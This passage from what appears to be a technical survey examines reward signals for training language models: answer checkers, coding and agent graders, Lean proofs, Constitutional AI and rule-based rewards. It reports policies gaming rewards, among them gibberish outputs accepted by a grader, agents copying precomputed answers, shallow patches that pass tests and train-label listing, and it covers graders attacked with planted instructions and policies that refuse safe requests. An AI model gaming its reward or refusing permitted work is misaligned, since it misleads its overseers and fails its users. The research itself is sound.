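Suppose all eight responses in a group for the problem with the reference π/4 are correct, but seven say 45° and one says π/4. If the checker can't convert degrees, the response in radians gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the policy learns to write angles in radians. That does little harm in itself, and once the policy has switched, the checker's error disappears from the training data. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to add a box to satisfy Math-Verify, and one that began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. The policy that switched to Chinese got a high reward but would be useless to an English speaker.

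The policy can't adapt if it never produces an answer in a form the checker accepts. A reference such as "any odd number of participants" may match none of the eight responses, even if all of them are right. Every response then scores 0, and the group contributes nothing to training. Xu and colleagues found that, early in training, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong in 50% of the groups, while language models did so in only 35%. Prime Verifier therefore discarded usable signal in the other 15% of groups. The losses also varied by source. In a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

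Developers often make the bias stronger by leaving out questions that a checker can't handle. To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues trained one policy on 5,000 questions with simple answers, mostly plain numbers, and another on 5,000 questions with harder-to-check answers, using Prime Verifier for both. The two policies did about equally well on MATH problems, at 72.6% and 72.4%. But on HardVerify-Math, a new benchmark of questions with hard-to-check answers, the policy trained on simple answers scored 53.0% and the other 58.6%. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because half of the new benchmark comes from the same collection as the harder-to-check training set, though the questions don't overlap.

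### A second opinion on rejected answers

Rule-based checkers are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so one way to correct their errors is to have a language model recheck only the answers they reject. A response scores 1 if either grader accepts it.

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for this purpose. They trained it on 159,000 answers that Prime Verifier had rejected or might reject, half of them correct, and it returns only "True" or "False". Adding it raised the policy's average score over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one starting model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another, while training used 6% more resources.

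Most of that gain comes from HardVerify-Math. Without it, the average improvement is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The 1.6 comes almost entirely from one set of competition problems, where the scores imply a difference of four questions out of 83. The training questions also favoured TinyV, because the researchers chose ones that Prime Verifier was known to get wrong. But they graded the three older benchmarks with Prime Verifier, so a policy that had learned to answer more freely may have lost marks there for correct answers. The evidence that TinyV helps is good for awkward answers but weak for ordinary ones.

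Huang and colleagues tried the same arrangement with Math-Verify and a small reasoning model not specially trained as a grader. On their training dataset, recall rose from 0.935 to 0.968 and precision fell from 0.995 to 0.986, so wrong answers rose from 0.5% to 1.4% of accepted responses. The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer.

They then fine-tuned the small model to recognise more of the correct answers. This made it more accurate on their test set but worse as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the policy learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the model accepted as correct. The training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. Even the best version of the policy from before the collapse averaged only 55.6%. The rule-based checker rejects the gibberish, but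 it can't prevent the failure because the small model can overrule it.

The xVerify models of Chen and colleagues were more reliable. Chen's team trained them on answers from 15 language models to multiple-choice, short-answer and other questions from 17 datasets. Every version was more than 95% accurate overall, both on similar questions and on a second test set drawn from seven other datasets. An xVerify model gives its verdict without reasoning first, so a deceptive answer has less opportunity to mislead it. Huang and colleagues attacked graders with empty symbols, gibberish, instructions to the grader and similar tricks. In the categories they highlight, no trick fooled the 3-billion-parameter xVerify more than 1.1% of the time, while some tricks fooled the model they had fine-tuned themselves up to 35% of the time. When they used xVerify for training, its rewards stayed within 0.004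 of GPT-4o's throughout.

Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points when used as the reward. Huang and colleagues report a larger gain, with a score of 21.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition compared with 15.3% using Math-Verify alone. But they report no other benchmark results for that run, and AIME was also where their untrained grader had shown its largest gain.

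A small improvement is plausible in mathematics, where Math-Verify already accepts about 93% of correct answers and the policy can learn to write some of the rest in a form that passes. Much of xVerify's advantage as a classifier may also lie in kinds of question that a mathematical training set doesn't contain. A second grader can help more where the rules reject more correct answers. In general science, where Math-Verify accepted 47% of correct answers, adding a grader built for such questions raised the policy's score on graduate-level science questions from 41.4% to 45.0%. This was the largest gain over rules alone that Huang and colleagues report for any of their three training sets.

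## Rewarding code, agent tasks and proofs by running them

Comparing a response with a reference answer works only when correct answers look alike. Thousands of programs can solve the same coding task, so developers run the program and check what it does. Agents leave files or database records that a grader can inspect, and a proof system can check a formal proof line by line. These graders often reject correct work and also accept incorrect work, whereas answer checkers in mathematics mostly make the first error.

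### How a coding task works

A developer can turn a past bug fix into a training task. Suppose an online shop's software rejected discount codes typed in lower case until a programmer fixed it. The developer freezes a copy of the code repository as it stood just before the fix, with the exact version of every library it needs. The instruction is the original bug report that SAVE10 works but save10 doesn't. Some of the hidden tests fail on the frozen copy and must begin to pass, such as one that enters save10 and checks for a discount. Others already pass and must keep passing, such as one that enters an expired code and checks for an error.

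For each response, the training system opens a fresh copy of the repository in a container, a sealed-off environment on a server. The policy reads files, runs commands and edits code, often over dozens of steps. When it finishes, the grader applies the edits to a clean copy, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The reward is 1 if both groups of tests pass and 0 otherwise.

Converting every code to capitals before looking it up fixes the bug. A patch that instead adds save10 as a special case still fails on save20, but it earns the full reward if the tests try no other lower-case code. A correct patch can also score 0 if a hidden test calls a helper function by the name the original programmer chose and the patch uses another name.

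Tasks in simulated applications follow the same pattern. For example, the agent works in a copy of a calendar, and the grader checks whether the right meeting is there at the end.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) lists some of the engineering requirements for running these environments at scale: stable connections over long runs, recovery from crashes, security that keeps the model inside the environment, and quick responses, since the agent waits after every action. Most environments run on CPUs, so a developer needs separate machines in addition to the GPUs.

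### Keeping the policy away from the grader

Hidden tests are useful only if the policy can't read or change them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents multi-step jobs such as searching logs or speeding up a program. The grader ran outside the agent's sandbox, read submissions from a single output folder and recomputed the expected results on data the agent never saw. Separate logs of every command showed whether the agent had taken a shortcut, such as copying precomputed answers from a readable folder or inventing plausible figures for an analysis it hadn't run.

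Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in two versions of the environment. The baseline followed the common practice of keeping grading scripts and task metadata in the same workspace as the agent's files. The hardened version restricted file access, protected the files that affect scoring, rejected malformed submissions and verified the intermediate steps. Hardening reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so removing the shortcuts didn't make the tasks noticeably harder. The stricter boundary around the grader was the most effective single measure and cut exploits by 41.5% on its own.

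These rates come from finished models that hadn't trained on the tasks. Training would reinforce every exploit that worked, so even a rate of 0.8% could grow. All 13 models also exploited harder versions of the tasks more often, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero going from 13.9% to 22.3%. The harder versions had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve legitimately. This is a problem for training because the tasks most useful to GRPO are ones the policy can't yet solve reliably.

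### Tests that accept wrong work

Even a perfectly isolated test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks built from real bug reports in Python projects. For 49 tasks from two of the projects, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan discarded exact copies of the original fix and ran most of the passing patches alongside it on 6 to 12 further inputs. On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the original fix.

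An earlier version of the audit put the figure at about 28.5%, which Gupta and Joshi quote, but it counted every passing patch as an exploit. In three of the 14 tasks it flagged, the supposedly wrong patches were the original fix, either unchanged or with a trivial change.

The rate also depends heavily on who attacks the tests:

| Model writing the patches | Tasks that accepted a patch unlike the original fix | Tasks where the difference showed on an input from the bug report |
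|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the more reliable measure of real errors, since a patch can differ from the original fix on some obscure input and still be a valid solution. All three attackers also saw the tests they had to pass, which a policy in training normally doesn't see.

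Attack rates measure what a test suite would let through. To find out how often passing patches from ordinary attempts are wrong, Rajan examined the recorded runs used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Each run was included because its patch had passed the tests. Of 873 patches, 19.4% gave a different result from the original fix on a case described in the bug report. Many of those differences were harmless, such as the order of items in a list, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. A review by a second model gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. In two other public training sets, the rates were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts.

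So a coding agent that is trying to solve the task passes the tests with a wrong solution much less often than an attacker can. Reinforcement learning could raise the agent's rate toward the attacker's.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that models had repeatedly failed. At least 59.4% were flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the instructions, such as a specific function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the instructions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit focused on tasks that models kept failing. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, would be flawed.

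OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the faults to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which left them too strict, too vague or misleading. That explanation makes sense because the programmers who wrote the projects' tests wanted to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others.

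A task that rejects every correct solution only wastes compute, but one that rejects most of them does more damage because training then favours responses that happen to guess the required function name over equally good ones.

Language models also write tests that reject correct code. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to block the wrong patches already found, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the original fix. The causes included wrong import paths and an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Adding those tests unchecked would replace false positives (wrong patches accepted) with false negatives (correct patches rejected).

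### An experiment with leaky tests

Audits of this kind show that test suites make errors, but not how those errors affect the trained policy. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and registered the main predictions in advance. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained one group of policies with the original tests as the reward and another with only the extended tests. Everything else was identical: 250 training tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 400 steps of GRPO and five repetitions per group.

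Policies trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more training reward than those trained on the extended tests. Zhang then graded both groups on 292 held-out tasks using extended tests. The policies trained on the extended tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74), a difference that could easily be zero. Both groups improved on the starting model. The weaker original tests inflated the reward without measurably harming the policies' ability.

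Part of the inflation came from faults in the extended tests, such as inputs that the task didn't allow. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded responses that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones, and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. Many of the others had failed because of these faults.

The genuine errors also seem to predate training, since the models Zhang sampled before training already produced most of the same wrong outputs. GRPO put little pressure on the models to produce them more often. A wrong program that passes scores 1, the same as a correct one, so GRPO doesn't favor it over correct programs in the same group. Wrong programs receive all the positive advantage only when nothing else in the group passes, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program.

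Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps to see whether the errors would spread given more time. The errors' share of the reward didn't grow. The evidence for this is fairly strong for one model, but the other's runs were so noisy that a rise of about four points over the full run would have gone undetected 63% of the time. The experiment shows that leaky tests can be harmless. But it used short exercises and models far smaller than those that labs train on repositories, so it can't rule out harm in longer tasks where a capable policy has more ways to cheat.

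### A shortcut that works on every task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that did mislead the policy. In each task, the policy is given descriptions of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a logical rule that explains the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east.

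The checker applied the answer to the trains in the task and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones. The answer "train 0 goes east" passes this check because it produces the right labels, but it doesn't explain them and can't be used to label a new train.

Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo 3 with this checker as the reward, up to a maximum of 10. They also scored its answers with a stricter checker, which renames the trains and cars before applying the answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names doesn't. The two scores rose together until about step 250, when the stricter score levelled off but the reward kept rising. By step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. In a second run that used the stricter checker as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

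This result probably differs from Zhang's because listing the labels works on every task. Each success makes the policy more likely to try it on the next one. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were failed attempts at particular exercises, and a mistake in one exercise was of little use in another. For the largest recurring error, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

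Released models also list labels. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5-nano did this 184 times and the larger GPT-5 once. GPT-5-mini never did it at its lowest reasoning setting but did it on more than 80 of 1,000 tasks at its highest. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 produced no such lists, while Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, produced 13. Helff and colleagues found none in models trained without verifiable rewards. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, so the two controlled runs are better evidence of the cause.

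### What a proof system certifies

Rewards for formal proofs can also mislead. In Lean, the proof system most often used for this kind of training, a small program called the kernel checks every step, but this shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person or a language model has to translate that statement from ordinary mathematics, and Lean can't check whether the translation is right.

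Small details in a translation can change a problem's meaning. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose the problem is to prove that a − b + b = a for all integers, and the translation declares a and b as natural numbers. With a = 2 and b = 3, Lean computes 2 − 3 = 0 and then 0 + 3 = 3, so the translated statement is false and every honest attempt to prove it will score 0. A bad translation can also make a problem too easy. If it assumes that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows from the contradiction, and a trivial proof earns the full reward.

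In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of these came with a mechanical proof of a defect. Half of the 398 were in one benchmark, which had declared claims as axioms, meaning assumptions that any proof may cite. The released versions overlap, so the totals count some defects more than once.

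The defects can make scores too low or too high. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one proof-writing model went from solving none of them to solving three, and another went from none to two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the models' pass rates on another benchmark. One weak statement was discovered only when Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it. The statement was supposed to express an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

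The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20, Lean had a bug that let it report success for some proofs the kernel hadn't properly checked, which affected at least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Training therefore needs an up-to-date version of Lean and a check on which axioms each proof uses.

Translation is a bigger risk when it happens during grading. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them. Its precision is 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong even though the formal statement was proved.

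Language models can help find bad translations, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 92 problems with known defects. It caught 91% of the defects for $6.86, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The audit prompt in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) suggests proving or disproving special cases of the statement, which is more decisive. Trying a = 2 and b = 3 would expose the subtraction error.

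### Repairing tests

Confirming that a faulty test suite has been repaired takes more care than finding the fault. The first version of Rajan's audit reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had repaired 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60. The model wrote tests against the wrong patches, the pipeline discarded any test that failed on the original fix, and a model judge decided whether the remaining tests would block the wrong patches.

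Rajan later ran the tests on the incorrect patches instead of relying on the judge. Three of the 11 tasks needed no repair, and execution confirmed repairs on only two of the other eight. A software error had aimed many of the tests at the wrong targets, which explains part of the shortfall. Another run, which cost $5.57, did not have this error but left out the check against the original fix. In that run, the judge still claimed seven repairs, and execution confirmed one. Across all the runs, execution could confirm or refute 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked a patch, and only 31 were right.

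The remedy is to run each test on both the original fix and the wrong patch, and keep it only if the fix passes and the wrong patch fails. With that rule, Rajan got working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set and for all nine in another. The second audit covered 400 rewarded runs and cost $2.51.

A developer can also predict which tasks need attention. Before training, Zhang drew 16 responses to each task from the starting model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Across tasks, this failure rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that later appeared in training. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of the false positives. The method needs a stronger set of tests, and a developer who already has one could train on it instead. The audit would still be useful then,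 because a high failure rate can also mean that the stronger tests are wrong.

Repairs by people cost more. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to $84 per task, less than the price of a new one. But when Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks from the repaired version, 23 accepted a wrong patch.

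For tasks that produce data instead of code, Rajan tested the graders without using a language model. He damaged the correct output in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and submitted the result. Five of the 40 graders for scientific tasks accepted clearly wrong outputs, including one that checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. Rajan's model-driven attacks had missed all five.

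## Turning written rules into a reward

Developers can't check every response by running it. No program can test whether a refusal is polite, or whether a chatbot should have refused at all, so for behaviour like this they write rules for a judge to apply.

The judge can compare responses to produce training data for a reward model, or it can score each response directly as part of the reward. Comparison requires fewer written rules, since one broad principle can cover many cases. Direct scoring gives the developer closer control over what earns reward but needs far more detailed rules.

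### Comparing responses under principles

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 16 harmlessness principles for Constitutional AI. Under one of them, the judge must choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

Training began with a supervised stage. A model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to elicit harmful answers. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time under a randomly drawn principle. For example, when a user asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, and in the revision it explained that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, so that reinforcement learning could start from a policy that behaved reasonably well.

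In the reinforcement learning stage, this policy generated two responses to each harmful request. The judge received them as options A and B of a multiple-choice question, together with one of the 16 principles. Bai and colleagues normalised the judge's probabilities for the two options and used them as the label. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B would give a label of 75% for A. These soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

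Calibration broke down when the judge reasoned before answering. The judge usually ended its reasoning by naming a winner, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Under the reward-model formula, clamping a 99% label to 60% reduces the target gap between the two scores from 4.6 points to 0.4.

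The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful than policies trained on human labels for both qualities.

That result doesn't show that the AI labels were better than human labels made to the same standard. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it told workers to choose the more harmless response, and evasive replies such as "I can't answer that" often won. By the time of the final comparison, it was telling workers to prefer a response that explained the objection. The policy trained on human labels was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it had learned. The episode is better evidence that written principles are convenient, because they are easier to revise than human labels.

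The reward model was also open to reward hacking. With too much training, the policy became harsh towards users or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated responses seemed to help, though Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading samples.

### AI comparisons against human ones

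*RLAIF vs. RLHF* provides a cleaner test because humans and the AI labeled the same datasets. The AI judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, was given no constitution. It was prompted to choose the better response, in some cases with detailed instructions like those human annotators receive.

In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, so neither was clearly better. For harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-label policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the starting model. An evasive reply counts as harmless on this measure, so the 88% figure isn't evidence that the policy remained useful.

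The judge's written instructions made little difference. Detailed instructions raised its agreement with human preferences on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4%, but changed agreement on the two dialogue tasks by less than one percentage point. The size of the judge mattered more. With the best prompt for summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest. People agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time on this dataset, but Lee and colleagues tested the largest model only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, so its score doesn't show that it judges better than a person.

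Even with the smallest judge, which was the same size as the policy, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model. The judge rated each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the ten ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge put 0.2 on a rating of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, the average would be 7.1, or about 0.36 after rescaling to the range from −1 to 1 used in training. When both policies were trained with the same small judge, people preferred this policy's summaries to those of the policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons: a reward model loses some of the judge's information, and it becomes outdated as the policy changes.

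### How much a stronger teacher explains

A gain from AI feedback can be misleading if the policy started from poor examples. Sharma, Keh and colleagues noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that many open models were first trained to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5 and then trained on comparisons made by GPT-4. The improvement in the feedback stage might come from the use of comparisons, or from GPT-4 being a better model than GPT-3.5.

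They separated the two explanations by training policies on the same prompts in different ways. One policy imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then trained on GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the other 90%. Another imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and received no feedback. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older model.

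For most of the base models, feedback from GPT-4 raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for all of them. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the imitation stage, its feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. The test favoured feedback, because the model that judged the policies had also supplied the preferences they were trained on.

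This is probably because a comparison can only promote a response already in the pair. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Feedback improves the student, but too few of the student's samples are near the teacher's level for it to catch up.

The result is limited because the main experiments used direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and tested only how well policies followed general instructions. A lab training the strongest available model also has no better teacher to imitate. Lee and colleagues came close to that situation in helpful dialogue, where the policy started from the same model that served as the judge. People still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time, a gain that a stronger teacher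 can't explain. The finding matters most to developers of smaller models, who should try imitating the judge's own answers before collecting its comparisons.

### Scoring each response against the rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards put the rules directly into the reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) object in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the meaning of "harmful" to the judge. They wanted to specify which requests the policy should refuse and in what tone.

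The rules sort requests into three groups. The policy should comply with safe requests, including ones that merely mention a dangerous subject. It should give requests for criminal advice a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. It should give requests for self-harm methods a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the person's distress and gently encourages them to seek help.

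Mu and colleagues broke these rules down into 21 yes-or-no propositions about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's values or contains disallowed content. The judge reads the conversation and answers yes or no to each. The training system records the probability of "yes", so a doubtful case can score 0.6.

Ranking rules then combine the propositions into five classes. An ideal hard refusal apologises, states that the model can't help and adds nothing else. A refusal that also cites a safety policy has a minor style flaw, which puts it in the class of minimum acceptable style. A judgemental refusal is unacceptable. The other two classes are for responses that make no sense in the conversation and for disallowed content. The system multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define each class, then rescales the five products to add up to 1.

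The reward is a weighted sum added to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is one of the judge's probabilities, and each w is its weight. For a hard refusal there are 20 probabilities, 15 for propositions and 5 for classes.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response with the forbidden content. Automatic filters checked that each response had the intended traits, so the correct order was known without human ranking. The fitting procedure then minimises a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which one response should rank above the other:

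loss for a pair = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response are enough.

### A request that should be refused

Suppose a user asks for malicious software. The helpfulness scores below are invented, but Mu and colleagues set the class weights by hand to compare them with the fitted weights. For simplicity, the example ignores the individual propositions and assumes the judge is certain of each class.

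| Response | Helpfulness score | Class weight | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Refusal that cites a safety policy | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.63 |
| Working malicious code | 1.0 | −1 | 0.00 |

The malicious code would easily score highest on helpfulness alone, and the ideal refusal would score lowest. The class weights reverse the order, but two of the gaps are still too small to avoid a loss. The ideal refusal leads the flawed one by 0.57, for a loss of 0.43, and the flawed refusal leads the code by 0.63, for a loss of 0.37. The ideal refusal leads the code by 1.20, so that pair adds no loss.

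Fitting would therefore move the scores further apart. Multiplying all three weights by 1.65 would give totals of 1.85, 0.85 and −0.65, and the loss would be zero for every pair. The actual procedure adjusts each weight separately, using thousands of prompts.

The margin is useful because the helpfulness score varies. On another prompt, the flawed refusal might score 0.7 points higher on helpfulness, cancelling a correct but narrow lead. The margin also protects against uncertainty in the judge's classifications. If the judge gave the malicious code only a 50% chance of being disallowed and a 50% chance of being a refusal with a minor flaw, the code would score 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67 with the hand-set weights, slightly more than the genuine refusal.

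In OpenAI's tests, the size of the weights made a large difference. A mid-sized policy trained with the hand-set weights gave an ideal refusal to only 2.9% of the requests that called for one. With fitted weights it did so 76.7% of the time. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised the figure to 67.5%, but the policy then complied with fewer safe requests, 87.7% compared with 93.7% for the fitted weights. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the column headings for safety and over-refusal. The figures here follow its main text.)

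### Rules against human safety labels

For the main comparison, OpenAI trained three large policies. One used only helpfulness data, another added human safety labels, and the third added rule-based rewards instead. Researchers on the team then assessed the responses without knowing which policy had written them:

| Training data or reward | Safe | Not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
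| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The evaluation covered 283 requests that called for an answer and 70 that called for a hard refusal. The safety figures include responses to both kinds, so the 2.7-point difference between the last two policies is only nine or ten responses.

On public prompts scored by automated graders, the policy trained on human labels also gave safer responses but refused more harmless questions than the policy trained with rules. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 98.8% of responses safe for the policy trained on human labels and 95.2% for the policy trained with rules. On 198 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, GPT-4 judged that the policy trained on human labels answered 95.5% and the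 policy trained with rules answered 99.5%. This gap in over-refusal is much smaller than in the human evaluation, which included the same 198 questions.

Mu and colleagues combine safety and willingness to answer in one score that weights them equally. The policy trained with rules scores 97.1, and the policy trained on human labels scores 91.7. A developer who considers a dangerous answer much worse than a needless refusal could still reasonably choose the policy trained on human labels.

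Some of that policy's caution came from faults in its dataset. The first version of the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had written or selected four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example. Across the whole dataset, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but its faults were enough to make the policy overcautious. OpenAI repaired the dataset by adding a refusal as a bad example for every safe prompt.

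Direct scoring avoids this failure because the judge penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one. The training prompts still need some balancing, though. Changing the ratio of unsafe to safe prompts traded safety against over-refusal, and the policy handled self-harm requests poorly until OpenAI increased their share.

OpenAI's larger internal evaluation is weaker evidence because it reused the propositions from training. The prompts were new and the fitted weights weren't used, but the same kind of judge checked responses for refusals and disallowed content. If the policy had learned to write responses that the judge misclassified, the evaluation would probably have misclassified them too. The human assessments and Llama Guard don't have this problem.

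Imitation might explain some of the gain, as in the work by Sharma and colleagues, because OpenAI fine-tuned the policy on the ideal synthetic responses before reinforcement learning. After this fine-tuning, a mid-sized policy gave ideal hard refusals 56.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning then reduced the rate to zero when the reward covered only helpfulness, but raised it to 76.7% when the reward also included the rules.

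### How good the judge has to be

Yes-or-no questions are easier for a judge than rating a whole response under a long policy, but they still need a capable model. OpenAI tested judges of four sizes on its 518 human-labelled responses. Average accuracy was 43.8% for the smallest, 68.1% and 74.8% for the next two, and 93.6% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. OpenAI had tuned the judge's prompts on the same responses, so these figures may be a little high.

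The averages don't show how widely accuracy varied between propositions. The second-largest judge was right only 29.1% of the time about whether a response stated an inability to comply, while the next smaller one was right 94.4% of the time. A developer can't assume that a judge that is better on average is better at every rule.

A poor judge did less damage to the reward than its accuracy suggests. With the smallest judge, the combined reward ranked a worse response above the ideal refusal in only 5.2% of comparisons on requests that called for a hard refusal, probably because the fitting procedure can give negative weight to answers the judge consistently gets wrong. But on safe requests the error rate was 32.7%, compared with 1.5% for the largest judge. In training, policies were about equally safe with judges of any size, but larger judges reduced over-refusal, so using a smaller judge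 to save money would mostly hurt users with legitimate questions.

### Omissions and the judge's own leanings

Detailed rules make a developer's choices visible, but they can't penalise a fault that no one has written down. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some human annotators favoured responses to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. The rules for soft refusals discourage giving such specific resources. Without such a rule, the choice would have depended on the helpfulness score, which reflects its annotators' preferences.

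A judge can also depart from clear rules. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found an example by combining comparison with direct scoring. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty. Overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items, so a higher score on an item always means more of that behaviour.

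Three open models then scored responses on the 89 items most relevant to the experiments and separately ranked the same responses under the constitution. For each model, a linear fit gave the item weights that best reproduced its rankings from its scores. These weights show roughly what each model rewards when it is told to follow the constitution.

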